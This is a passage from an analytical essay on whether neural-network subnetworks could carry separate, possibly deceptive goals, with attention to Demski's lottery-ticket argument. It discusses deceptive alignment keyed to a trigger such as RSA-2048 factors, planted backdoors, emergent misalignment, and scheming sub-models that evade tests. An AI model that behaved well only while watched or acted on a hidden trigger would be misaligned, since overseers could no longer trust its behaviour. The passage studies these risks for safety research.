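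The difference between these networks and BERT may come from the tasks. Matching the words in two sentences helps a network compare their meanings, but detecting a digit's color doesn't help it recognize the digit's shape. A network can therefore build on word matching to learn the correct method, whereas the color shortcut needs units that don't contribute to the correct method.

Subnetworks for different goals can be nearly identical when the tasks have most of their steps in common. Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, studied a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle toward a crab, a shell or an octopus, whichever an extra input specifies. They learned a separate mask for each target. Only about 1.5% of the network's weights distinguished between the targets, and about 85% of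 those connected the extra input to the next layer. The network could thus use almost the same weights to pursue any of the targets. But the full network performed rather poorly and about equally on all the underwater tasks, so the masks had little difference in behavior to isolate.

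## The argument that sub-models could hold different goals

The subnetworks that Bhaskar and colleagues cut out of BERT make different predictions about sentences, but nobody would say that they have different goals. Abram Demski, in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), gave an argument that sub-models could. If training selects among sub-models that exist from the start, an untrained network may already contain deceptive ones, and training may not select against them. Demski first used this argument against one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly, but later became less sure that it was silly.

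### A second training regime

Call the real training regime T. It covers both the examples and the way training scores the answers. The argument then has four steps:

1. Developers train a network with T.
2. Someone clever enough could design another regime, T′, that would produce the same or nearly the same behavior on T's examples but harmful behavior on some other inputs.
3. If training only selects, the sub-model that T′ would select is already in the untrained network, whichever regime the developers use.
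4. That sub-model does as well on T's examples as a harmless one, so T has no reason to reject it and may well select it.

The developers could therefore end up with a network that behaves as if T′ had trained it, although nobody ever ran T′.

Regimes like T′ exist. Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* defines a backdoor as a modification that changes a model's behavior on inputs with a secret trigger but leaves it mostly unchanged on ordinary inputs. For example, an attacker might add photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker to the training data and label them as speed limit signs. The network would then read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread those with the sticker.

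The Alignment Research Center compares this with deceptive alignment, in which an AI system reasons about its training objective and performs well unless it finds clues that it has left training. Such a clue could be something developers cannot fake, and one example from discussions of the subject is the factorization of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge. Developers can't include the factors in a training example if they don't know them.

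Whether the untrained network already contains the harmful sub-model depends on what "contains" means. If it is enough that some mask would produce the sub-model, then by Pensia and colleagues' theorem a large enough untrained network almost certainly contains it. But T can select the sub-model only if gradient descent favors it in the intact network, where everything the mask would remove is still connected. The extraction claim is therefore enough to show that a deceptive sub-model is in the network, but the argument also needs the selection claim to show that training would bring it out. In a related discussion, one commenter compared subnetworks to the smaller graphs inside a complete graph, which joins every pair of points. The smaller graphs are all present but not necessarily active.

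*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* concludes that there is too little evidence to accept the conjecture that training finds winning tickets. It describes a test, based on a suggestion by Daniel Filan, that would compare a ticket found by pruning a trained network with one found by searching for a mask on the untrained network. Almost identical tickets would be strong evidence that training develops something already present. Zhou and colleagues' results on MNIST suggest that the tickets would differ, since masks trained for use on an untrained network worked far better on it than the mask from ordinary pruning did.

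Chen (2022), in *Quarantine Sparsity Can Uncover the Trojan Attack Trigger for Free*, pruned image classifiers that already had backdoors and found a "winning Trojan lottery ticket", a subnetwork that keeps nearly all of the backdoor but classifies ordinary images no better than chance. A mask can therefore isolate a harmful part of a network. But the deceptive ticket in Demski's argument must do as well as a harmless sub-model on T's examples. This one fails on them, so it could not replace a working classifier, only add to one. Training had also already given these networks a backdoor, so the result is not evidence that anything harmful was there at the start.

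### The assumption under attack

In the discussion of the post, Demski generalized the idea as the "ensemble learning hypothesis", which holds that a large network is in effect a collection of many candidate hypotheses, and that learning searches among them for one that works well. If so, a network large enough to learn either deceptive or honest behavior would have to represent both before training began.

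Demski was criticizing a family of safety arguments that work like a proof by induction. They assume that an untrained network is not deceptive, then try to show that training never turns a non-deceptive network into a deceptive one. Most such proposals focus on the training steps and take the initial assumption for granted. If the ensemble learning hypothesis is right, that assumption is false, and a method that works only in the absence of deception can't get started. Demski called this objection "a bit sloppy".

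The inductive arguments can still work with the weaker starting assumption that no deceptive subnetwork in the untrained network has enough influence on the network's behavior for training to strengthen it. They don't have to assume that the untrained network contains no deceptive subnetworks, an assumption that the theorems on random networks rule out anyway. Most of the objections to Demski's argument are reasons to think that the weaker assumption holds.

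### Whether harmless tickets outnumber deceptive ones

Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that a deceptive ticket could be present from the beginning and still lose because harmless tickets outnumber it. The network as a whole would then behave well, even though the deceptive ticket scored as well as the others. Demski accepted this as a possible answer if the mathematics worked out.

Some people expect the opposite ratio. One commenter argued that, under the tangent-space version of the hypothesis, in which training in effect picks at random among the tickets that fit the data, deceptive agents with good scores should outnumber aligned ones. One possible reason comes from a toy model in another discussion, in which a planner understands that it is in training. Almost any goal would lead the planner to behave well for now, because good behavior helps it pursue that goal later. An honest planner would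 need the particular goal that its developers intended, which may be complicated to specify. Many deceptive goals would then fit the training data for each honest one.

Counting goals gives a probability only if training is equally likely to produce each of them. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) explicitly assumes this as a simplification, with training drawing a goal uniformly from all those consistent with the training rewards. The result depends heavily on whether one counts goals or weight settings. Suppose 1,000 deceptive goals and one honest goal fit the data, and that a million weight settings produce each deceptive goal while nine billion produce the honest one. The chance of getting a deceptive goal is then 99.9% if one picks a goal at random, but only 10% if one picks a weight setting at random.

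Gradient descent makes neither kind of random choice. In Merrill and colleagues' experiment on grokking, two groups of units fitted the training data equally well, and weight decay favored one of them. Network size doesn't settle the question either, because a larger network has more tickets of both kinds.

### Whether the second regime creates the deception

Kokotajlo also suggested that T′ might make a ticket deceptive instead of finding one that already was. He compared this to brainwashing a person to commit murder on hearing a codeword, while leaving their behavior otherwise unchanged. The "ticket" that would make this possible is already inside the person, but it is simply the person, and the codeword does nothing without the brainwashing.

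Demski agreed that this fits the original lottery ticket hypothesis and would remove the worry, but thought it fit the tangent-space version less well. In that version, each ticket is a complete function with its behavior on every input already fixed, so T′ could only select one.

This seems to be the most damaging objection, because the original hypothesis is about how well a subnetwork can learn. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* stresses that a winning ticket has some property that makes it efficient to train, but is not already trained. T and T′ could therefore start from the same ticket and turn it into different things, so we can't infer what T will produce from what T′ would produce. T might still create a deceptive model, but that risk would not depend on the untrained network containing one.

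### Whether weak deception would grow

Adam Shimi questioned whether training would strengthen a trace of deception. The usual argument that deception entrenches itself applies to models that are already good at it, since making them less deceptive would raise their loss. A model that deceives only slightly or clumsily gains little from doing so. Shimi compared this to having friends who are so bad at lying that it isn't worth trying. So training can probably find small changes that lower such a model's loss without making it more deceptive.

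Demski agreed but replied that the amount of deception needed will vary with the training method, and that anyone who relies on an honest starting point has to deal with the question.

Language models do learn some skills whose parts are useless alone. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* discusses Neel Nanda's example of the induction circuit, which combines two attention heads. Each head lowers the loss only if the other is present, so it is puzzling that gradient descent builds either. A random network may already have a head that spreads its attention evenly over earlier words, which would be a crude substitute for the first head but good enough to make the second slightly useful. As each head improved, improving the other would lower the loss more.

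To see how much the starting point matters, suppose the benefit is the product of the two parts' strengths, a × b. The benefit of a small increase in a is then proportional to b. If b is 0.01, the push to strengthen a is a fiftieth of what it would be if b were 0.5, and even slight weight decay might cancel it.

Deception that relies on reasoning needs at least a goal, some understanding of what training rewards, and a way to use that understanding to choose actions. A random network could easily contain an attention head that spreads its attention evenly, but it is much harder to see how it could contain even a crude version of all these parts. This supports Shimi's objection for networks at the start of training. It is less reassuring later, when the network may have learned to plan and to understand its situation for other reasons.

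### The rock

Alex Flint, who summarized Demski's post, remarked that a rock "contains" many deceptive agents in the same sense. Anyone who views the rock as a giant mixture of computations will surely find some that implement such agents.

The rock doesn't affect what those computations do, because the observer supplies them by choosing how to read the rock. A mask on a random network is similar, since specifying the mask takes about as much information as listing the weights of the network it produces. Flint's comparison is therefore a good reply to anyone who argues only from the fact that such sub-networks exist.

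Unlike a rock, a neural network is trained, and gradient descent changes it according to what its parts contribute to the output. A deceptive computation that already had some effect on the output could therefore grow. A search over masks cannot show whether an untrained network contains such a computation, because that depends on how the network behaves with nothing masked.

### Hypotheses that fight for control

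Demski has also described the lottery ticket hypothesis as the idea that a large network is a bag of hypotheses, with different parts competing for control much as hypotheses do in Bayesian updating. The parts can compete without any desire for control. Readers discussed a sub-model that writes random material into a system's logs. If the system later has to predict those logs, the sub-model has an advantage because it can predict its own additions better than its rivals can.

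Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight, and one of them adds a random digit to each log entry. It assigns each digit it adds a probability of 0.9, while its rival assigns 0.1. Each entry multiplies the odds by nine, so after three entries the first hypothesis is ahead by 729 to 1. It has gained influence by making the world harder to predict, without any planning. One reader pointed out that this works only if the system has to predict the log entries. Another doubted that gaining influence by having information other subnetworks lack is usually a fault, except when the subnetwork created the fact itself.

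The calculation assumes that each hypothesis gets its own score, as in Bayesian updating, but ordinary training scores only the network's combined output.

### Local search

A related objection came up in a discussion of a safety proposal that keeps many models, tracks the posterior probability of each and acts only when they agree. If one of the models is accurate, it can block any harmful action by disagreeing. One participant doubted that real training would ever work this way, because local search needs far less computation than Bayesian updating over a large population of models. Gradient descent is a local search that keeps a single setting of the weights and repeatedly moves it a small step.

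Another participant replied that any effective learning algorithm has to approximate Bayesian inference, at least in the sense of learning from a reasonable number of examples. The first participant accepted that gradient descent must do something approximately Bayesian, but thought it might only find the single most probable hypothesis. The proposal needed a list of the leading hypotheses with their probabilities. Training several networks from different random starts might produce one, but the first participant expected models from the same training process to be highly correlated. Fort and colleagues trained image classifiers separately and found that their predictions differed substantially, though this does not show that such models would have different goals.

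A commenter on *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* defended the population picture, in which a large network encodes many candidate circuits and gradient descent explores them all in parallel, using far less computation because the candidates share the computations they have in common. But this sharing also makes the candidates unlike Bayesian hypotheses, which stay the same while their probabilities change. An update that improves one candidate can also change what the others would do on inputs that never appear in training.

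This matters because a deceptive sub-model would have to survive training. In the earlier example, the hypothesis that the coin will change at New Year keeps its content and its weight relative to the plain biased hypothesis. But nothing in a network preserves a connection whose only use is to produce harmful behavior after a trigger that training never includes. Updates to other parts may make the connection useless, and weight decay shrinks it. If weight decay multiplies the connection by 0.9999 at each step, less than 1% of its original strength remains after 50,000 steps.

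A planner that deceives by reasoning would be less vulnerable, because it would use the same knowledge and planning to do well in training and to decide when to stop behaving well. Training would therefore maintain most of what it needed. But training would protect the planner only once its planning worked well enough to affect the network's score, so Shimi's objection applies again.

### What a goal requires

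A network can behave harmfully on some other input without having a goal. The classifier that misreads stop signs with stickers has a backdoor, but it does not steer anything toward an outcome. Demski distinguishes two kinds of trained system that might. A mesa-searcher pursues an objective by running its own optimization, such as comparing plans. "Mesa-controller" is a broader term for a system that steers effectively toward an objective by any strategy, including simple feedback, as in a thermostat, and memorized responses.

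Richard Ngo objected that this definition of a mesa-controller covers any highly competent system. Demski then required that a mesa-controller not be totally myopic, though Demski was unsure how to define "totally myopic" exactly. A system that answers each question without regard to anything beyond it isn't steering the world in a particular direction, even if its answers are bad. A controller and a searcher that are equally effective are equally concerning, so the internal method matters less than the result.

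These definitions are about systems that act, but a sub-model inside a network never acts alone. A thermostat that isn't connected to a heater still switches at 20 degrees, but it doesn't keep any room at that temperature. The same applies to a subnetwork that would pursue some outcome under a mask. If it has no influence on the intact network, it can't bring about that outcome until the mask is applied.

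To have a goal within the network, a sub-model would have to influence the network's actions in favor of the same outcome across different situations. If the usual route to that outcome were blocked, for example, the sub-model should push toward another. Removing it from the intact network should make the network worse at reaching that outcome while leaving its other abilities mostly in place. The shared heads in BERT fail this test because removing them damages a general ability to compare words.

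Sharing an output also makes it harder for a sub-model to plan. Suppose a sub-model determines each action with probability 0.1, and its plan needs five particular actions in a row that the rest of the network would not take. The plan succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. To do better, the sub-model would have to predict what the rest of the network will do and choose plans that still work. Training would give it little practice at this, because the sub-models agree during training and interfere with one another only when their goals diverge.

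These difficulties mostly disappear if the sub-models share one planner. Demski suspects that the most worrying systems represent their objectives explicitly. Flint summarizes the reasoning by saying that a compact description of an objective makes a system powerful because it lets the system push toward the same outcome from many different situations. Such a network might have one model of the world and one planner, with two objectives competing to direct them. Liu and colleagues' underwater vehicle is a modest precedent, since its network used almost the same weights for all three targets. But an input set the target, so the network did not have three goals competing at once.

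### Averaging two goals

The average of two agents' choices can be quite different from the choice of one agent with the average of their goals. Suppose two equally weighted sub-models choose among three actions, using their scores for the actions as logits. The last two columns give the probabilities of the combined choice.

| Action | First sub-model's score | Second sub-model's score | Arithmetic mean | Normalized geometric mean |
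| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 | 47.6% | 10.7% |
| B | 0 | 10 | 47.6% | 10.7% |
| C | 7 | 7 | 4.7% | 78.7% |

Under the arithmetic mean, the network nearly always chooses the option that one of the sub-models scores highest, while under the geometric mean it usually chooses the compromise, C, which neither sub-model would often choose alone. The geometric mean averages the logits, which here means averaging the scores, so the network does exactly what a single agent with the averaged goal would do.

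The choice of mean matters even more when one sub-model is malign. Let a benign sub-model have a weight of 0.9 and take some harmful action with probability 0.001, while a malign one has a weight of 0.1 and takes it with probability 0.9. The arithmetic mean is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0909

or about 9.1%. For the geometric mean, the harmful action gets 0.001^0.9 × 0.9^0.1 = 0.00197, and not taking it gets 0.999^0.9 × 0.1^0.1 = 0.794. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives 0.0025, or 0.25%. The malign sub-model thus has about 37 times as much effect under the arithmetic mean.

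The lower figure depends on the benign sub-model giving the action a very low probability. If it gave the action a probability of 0.5 instead, the arithmetic mean would be 54% and the geometric mean 55%. The protection could therefore disappear in an unfamiliar situation, where the benign sub-model has learned nothing about the action.

When sub-models each add to a network's logits, their predictions combine geometrically, as those of dropout's subnetworks approximately do. To produce the arithmetic mean, the network would have to compute each sub-model's probabilities, average them, and convert the result back into logits. A network could learn to do this, but it requires more steps than adding the contributions.

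### One draw or ten

Most goals take more than one action to achieve, and the probability of a harmful action at a single step does not show how harmful actions are spread over time. For example, two systems might each run in episodes of ten steps. In the first, there is a 5% chance at the start of each episode that a malign model is randomly put in charge, and that model acts harmfully at every step. In the second, each step has an independent 5% chance of a harmful action.

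| | One draw per episode | A separate draw at each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of harmful acts per episode | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Episodes with at least one harmful act | 5% | 40% |
| Episodes in which all ten acts are harmful | 5% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| Episodes to inspect for a 95% chance of seeing harm | 59 | 6 |

The 40% is 1 − 0.95¹⁰. Testers who checked single steps at random would find the same rate of harm in both systems. But if serious harm requires a long series of coordinated acts, the system with one draw per episode is far more dangerous. Testers would also need to inspect about ten times as many of its episodes to notice anything wrong.

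A network that gives probabilities for one step at a time can still behave as if it had drawn a single sub-model, if its earlier actions change the sub-models' weights. In the example of the benign and malign sub-models, the weights start at 0.9 and 0.1, the predictions are combined by arithmetic mean, and the weights are updated by Bayes' rule after each act. One harmful act raises the malign sub-model's weight to 99% and makes the probability of another harmful act 89%. If the first act is harmless, the malign sub-model's weight falls to about 1.1%. Something similar could happen in a language model, because it reads its own earlier words as it writes, and experiments with personas provide evidence on whether it does.

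A scheming sub-model would not lose weight in this way, because it would take the same harmless actions as the benign one until it had an opportunity to cause harm. Its weight would still be 10% at that point, however long it had behaved well. If it then took a harmful action with probability 0.9, the network would take that action 9.1% of the time under the arithmetic mean.

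## Evidence from language models on sub-models with different dispositions

A language model can write as a pirate, a cautious lawyer or a character who wants power, depending on its prompt. One trained network can therefore produce many dispositions. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on whether each disposition has its own part of the network or the same parts produce them all.

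### Masks for personalities

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, looked for personalities by removing weights from models with 8 to 14 billion of them, without any further training. They ran a model on 128 sentences that fit a personality and recorded how active each internal signal was on average. Each weight then got a score:

score = size of the weight × average activity of the signal it multiplies

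For each unit, the mask keeps the incoming weights with the highest scores. Suppose a unit has incoming weights of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, and the mask keeps only one. If the three signals have average activities of 1, 2 and 3 on introverted texts, the scores are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, and the mask keeps the second weight. If the averages are 2, 1 and 3 on extraverted texts, the scores are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3, and the mask keeps the first.

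Ye and colleagues made masks for the 16 types of the Myers–Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people on four scales such as introvert–extravert. With 60% of the weights removed, one scoring method produced the intended type 75% of the time, and another did so 44% of the time. Yet masks for opposite ends of a scale differed in only 0.75% to 1.34% of their entries.

This does not mean that a personality occupies 1% of the network. Every score depends partly on the sizes of the weights, which are the same for every personality, so the masks would overlap heavily whatever texts were used. Overlap is also a poor guide to how similar two dispositions are. With the same basic method, the masks for seeking power and seeking wealth, two related dispositions, shared only 40% of the weights that either one kept.

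The power-seeking test pairs an answer that seeks power with one that does not, so guessing would score 50%. For this test, Ye and colleagues also made "contrastive" masks, which favor weights whose signals differ most between power-seeking and power-rejecting texts. The masks for the two dispositions are not allowed to keep any of the same weights.

| Method | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
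| Instruction in the prompt | 41.0% | 45.5% |
| Best ordinary mask | 52.0% | 59.5% |
| Best contrastive mask | 56.5% | 60.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 64.0% | 69.5% |

The improvement from 41.0% to 56.5% starts below chance, so a mask that merely damaged the model's tendency to choose the modest answer would also move its score toward 50%. Ye and colleagues give no score for random masks or for the unmasked model without a prompt, so their results can't rule this out. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 questions. Random guessing on 200 questions would often score anywhere from 43% to 57%, a range that includes the 56.5%. The result for Llama-3-8B is more clearly above chance. Damage alone also would not explain the result of a third test, about hallucinations, in which the best mask on Llama-2-13B scored 96.0% and the prompt scored 58.5%.

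Ye and colleagues argue that their subnetworks are real pathways in the model, and they support this with a test on Llama-3-8B. The unmasked model tested as ENFJ, and a mask changed its type to INFP. Restoring the removed weights in one part of an early layer changed the masked model's thinking–feeling score from 3–17 to 9–11 and its perceiving–judging score from 15–4 to 6–13. This shows that removing those weights helped produce the new personality, but it doesn't show whether the mask uncovered that personality or created it.

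The results therefore support the extraction claim for answers to a personality questionnaire, but only weakly for power-seeking. They don't show whether an INFP part influences the intact model. A strength of the method is that it takes only one number per signal from the sample texts, which leaves much less room for a mask to create new behavior than a search by gradient descent would.

### Specialists near the trained weights

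Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, altered weights instead of removing them. They made 500 copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, which had 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and added a small random number to every weight in each copy. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, none of the smallest model's copies did as well as the original, but 64% of the largest model's copies did at least as well. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the share was 8% for the smallest model and 60% for the largest. The copies that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others.

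This suggested a simple way to improve a model. Gan and Isola made 5,000 altered copies, tested each on 200 examples, kept the best 50 and answered every new question by a vote among them. They compared this method with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, using the same amount of training computation. On Countdown, the vote raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 64.8% to 85.0%, while PPO reached 69.0% and GRPO 68.5%. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 10.8% to 63.6%, while PPO and GRPO left that model at about 10%. On a chemistry task with the OLMo model, however, the vote scored 43.0% and GRPO 51.0%.

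In these comparisons, the vote combines 50 answers, while each competing method gives only one. When the models trained by reinforcement learning also voted over 50 answers, they reached about 79% on Countdown with the OLMo model. Some of the gain is also superficial. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, correcting the format of answers contributed 19.0 percentage points, and solving problems that the original model got wrong contributed 12.3.

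Gan and Isola propose thinking of trained weights as specifying "a distribution over models". The specialists in that distribution have other weight settings near the trained one. A running network uses only one setting, so the nearby specialists, however many there are, do not contribute to its output and are not sub-models in the sense of the averaging claim.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) then showed in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* that the method works without changing the weights. They made 5,000 "members" from the same model by giving each one a random list of numbers, one for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. At every step, a member adds its list to the model's logits and always picks the word or fragment with the highest total, so it has a fixed, arbitrary preference for some words over others. Selection and voting work as before. The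 table shows their results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, including a version in which the unchanged model answers 50 times with ordinary random sampling and the answers are combined by voting.

| Task | One answer, unchanged model | Vote, altered weights | Vote, random output preferences | Vote, ordinary randomness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
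| MATH-500 (competition math) | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad math) | 27.0% | 38.0% | 39.9% | 38.2% |
| Chemistry | 28.6% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 36.3% |

Across four models and seven tasks, altered weights and random output preferences did not differ significantly in 22 of 28 comparisons, and each did better in three of the other six. Random preferences were never significantly worse on the reasoning tasks. In a second set of experiments with fewer ensemble members, they scored higher in 13 of 15 reasoning comparisons, though chance could explain most of these differences.

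Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to varied answers, selection and voting, and their check on single specialists supports this. On Countdown, the best altered copy of the OLMo model beat the original by 11 points on the examples used to select it, but by only 2.4 points on new ones. Luck can produce an 11-point lead. If the scores of 5,000 equally good copies varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, we would expect the best to score about 11 points above the average.

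The experiments do not rule out useful structure near the trained weights, and those on language models stop at 7 billion weights. Selection still mattered on weaker models. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 24.9% on Countdown with ordinary randomness and voting, 33.2% with altered weights and 40.4% with random preferences.

### One push for every input

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the search for specialists in 18 models, with a stricter test for single copies. They made 300 altered copies at each of several noise levels, kept the 20 that did best on 32 problems, and counted a copy as an expert if it beat the original by at least 10 points on 64 new problems. On GSM8K they found experts in 12 of the 18 models, and on average 20% of the retested copies qualified. In two of the models 87% qualified, far too many to be luck. One of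 the two was Qwen2.5-3B, where Gan and Isola had found that much of the gain came from formatting.

The search did much worse on nine behaviors, such as copying the input or answering in bullet points. Only 1.3% of the retested copies were experts, and none in any model were experts at answering in French, like a pirate or as a grumpy critic. These three behaviors are the closest of the nine to dispositions, so the evidence for specialists near the trained weights does not extend to dispositions.

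Gröger and colleagues also studied what fine-tuning changes inside a model. They trained one list of numbers per layer and added it to the model's internal signals in the same way for every input. Over 17 tasks and 18 models, this method reached an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 62.0% for the unadapted models and 74.5% for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that can respond differently to each input. Because the added numbers are the same for every input, any difference in how the model treats two questions must come from the frozen network. Bringing out a skill this way is more like adjusting one network than switching to another network inside it.

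Work on personality traits also suggests that dispositions are adjustable quantities rather than separate sub-models. *Persona Cartography: Charting Language Model Personality* describes small weight changes that each strengthen or weaken one trait in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Multiplying a change by a number scales the trait, adding two changes roughly combines their effects, and reversing the sign of a change reverses its effect. If each trait came from a separate sub-model, there would be no obvious reason for a sign reversal to produce the opposite trait. In *DPN-LE*, Zheng et al. (2026) controlled personality in two models by intervening on only 0.5% of the neurons. This does not show that those neurons hold a personality by themselves, because a small set of neurons can also adjust a trait that depends on the rest of the network.

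Some traits are easier to bring out in a model than others. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to bring out 53 traits in two models by pushing their internal signals in a chosen direction. They sorted the traits into those the model already showed, those that a push could amplify, and those that resisted. By contrast, the theorems on random networks show that a large enough network has a mask for any behavior.

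A model's ability to respond to a push also develops during training. Gröger and colleagues tried to make OLMo-2-7B answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems at different stages of its initial training. After 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words), a constant push produced 7 or 8 of them, while LoRA produced at least 40. After 105 billion tokens, the push produced 38 to 41. The selection claim requires a disposition to exist already in the untrained model, but one that is easy to bring out of a finished model may have formed during training.

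### Models trained alike except for the seed

Demski's argument assumes that training data do not fully determine a model's disposition. If so, models trained identically except for the random seed might differ in how they misbehave, much as McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT differed on unfamiliar sentences.

Identically trained language models differ at least in which harmful requests they comply with. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports this for attempts to talk models out of refusing. It also cites a 2025 result by Fraser and colleagues that the seed used in harmless fine-tuning changes how harmful a model is overall.

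Ordinary randomness in a model's answers makes such differences hard to measure. The same paper cites Larsen (2026), who found that a model's decision to refuse or comply changed between repeated attempts on about a quarter of prompts. If a model were equally likely to refuse or comply on a quarter of prompts and always made the same decision on the rest, two identical copies, each asked once, would disagree on 12.5% of prompts. Researchers therefore have to give each model the same prompt many times before they can attribute a difference to the seed.

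They also need many training runs, and most studies have few. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behavior tends to misbehave much more broadly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice, with three seeds for each dataset. Three runs can show that an effect recurs but give only a rough idea of how much it varies.

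*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examined misalignment that arises when models learn to exploit flaws in how they are scored during training. Its main error bars pool many test results from each run, which the paper warns can understate the variation between runs, so it also reduces each run to a single score and compares the four or five runs in each condition. Models fine-tuned on synthetic documents differed from each of two groups that relied on prompts (p = 0.008 for both comparisons). This is the smallest p-value possible with so few runs, and it occurs only when every run in one group scores higher than every run in the other. The training method therefore mattered more than the seed in that experiment.

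As with the copies of BERT, differences between seeds do not show that any one model contains more than one disposition.

### Planted backdoors

When researchers plant a backdoor in a language model, they know what triggers the harmful disposition. They can then look for the parts responsible and remove them from the intact model, as Bhaskar and colleagues removed the shared heads from BERT.

*SafeSeek* (2026) applied this test to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests. Removing a very small set of connections effectively eliminated the backdoor and barely changed the model's other abilities. Its score went from 72.5% to 72.0% on the math test GSM8K, from 68.8% to 67.2% on the general knowledge test MMLU, and from 56.6% to 57.0% on the commonsense test HellaSwag. The paper concludes that the backdoor's parts are separate from those the model uses for reasoning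 and knowledge.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) disabled single attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by making them spread their attention evenly over the text, which stops a head from picking out particular words. Disabling one head in a critical layer cut the success rate of backdoors by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the type of trigger. Backdoors with different triggers ran through the same pathways. A backdoor may therefore be separable from the model's ordinary abilities but share parts with other backdoors, in which case we could not infer the number of harmful parts from the number of harmful behaviors.

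The parts removed in these experiments are also far from complete sub-models, because a few connections cannot process a request or write a fluent refusal. They can only detect the trigger and redirect the rest of the network, which processes the request and writes the response with or without the trigger. Fine-tuning added these backdoors to a finished model, which is often the easiest way to create something small and removable. A disposition that developed along with the model's general abilities might be much more entangled with them, as word matching was in BERT.

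### What a rate of misbehavior can show

Suppose testers run an AI agent equally often in each of 25 scenarios, and it cheats in 4% of runs. Very different agents would cheat at the same overall rate, so the rate isn't enough to conclude that the agent contains a cheating sub-model with a weight of 4%.

| Agent | Rate in each scenario | If one run offers several chances to cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
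| A cheating sub-model takes charge of 4% of runs | 4% in all 25 | It cheats at every chance or at none |
| One policy cheats whenever it meets a certain cue | 100% in one, 0% in the others | It cheats wherever the cue appears |
| One policy has a small random tendency to cheat | 4% in all 25 | Its cheating is scattered |

The overall rate depends on the choice of scenarios as well as on the agent. Adding 25 scenarios without the cue would halve the rate of the agent that responds to it, without any change in the agent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns of a real version of this problem, in which common remedies for emergent misalignment hide it so that it appears only when the context contains a trigger. Tests rarely include the trigger, so the average rate looks reassuring. A scheming sub-model that recognized the tests would not cheat in any of them, so even a rate of zero would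 not rule it out.

Repeating every scenario many times would expose the agent that responds to a cue. To tell the other two apart, testers would have to look at how an agent's choices within a run are correlated, as an example from Dufour and colleagues shows. A model chooses twice between A and B, with a 60% chance of picking A the first time and a 60% chance of picking B the second. Its randomness is either drawn anew for each choice or shared by both, like a member's fixed preference for certain words.

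| Randomness | A, then A | A, then B | B, then A | B, then B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh at each choice | 24% | 36% | 16% | 24% |
| Same for both choices | 40% | 20% | 0% | 40% |

In both rows, the model picks A 60% of the time at the first choice and 40% at the second. The difference between the rows appears in the pairs of choices, not in these separate rates. The same applies to the earlier comparison between drawing a malign model once per episode and drawing one at every step.

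But even a complete record of behavior can't show whether an ordinary language model contains a sub-model. Such a model computes the probability of each next word only from the text so far, so a sub-model that controlled a run could stay in control only through what it had written. In the earlier example of the benign and malign sub-models, one harmful act made another far more likely. A single policy that had learned to continue as it began could have exactly the same probabilities. For any mixture of models, there is one model that gives every next word the same probability after every possible text.

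Telling them apart therefore requires looking inside the network. Researchers could first read the probability of a harmful action directly from the logits, instead of waiting for the action to occur. This would detect a one-in-a-million tendency that would take too many runs to observe. They could then look for an internal signal that accompanies the tendency. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found a "toxic persona" signal that most strongly controls emergent misalignment and can predict whether a model will show it. If such a signal pushed slightly toward harmful actions even in runs where the model behaved well, that would fit a sub-model with a low weight. If it stayed inactive until a certain cue appeared, a policy that responds to context would be the better explanation.

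The most informative test would again be to remove the suspected part from the intact network. If it is a sub-model with its own goal, cheating should fall even in scenarios that were not used to find it, and removing random parts of the same size should not have this effect. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a network can have more than one way to produce the same behavior. When Gröger and colleagues kept only the part of a LoRA update that was the same for every input, the models retained 85% of their gain on the 17 tasks, but when they removed only that part, the models still retained 61%.
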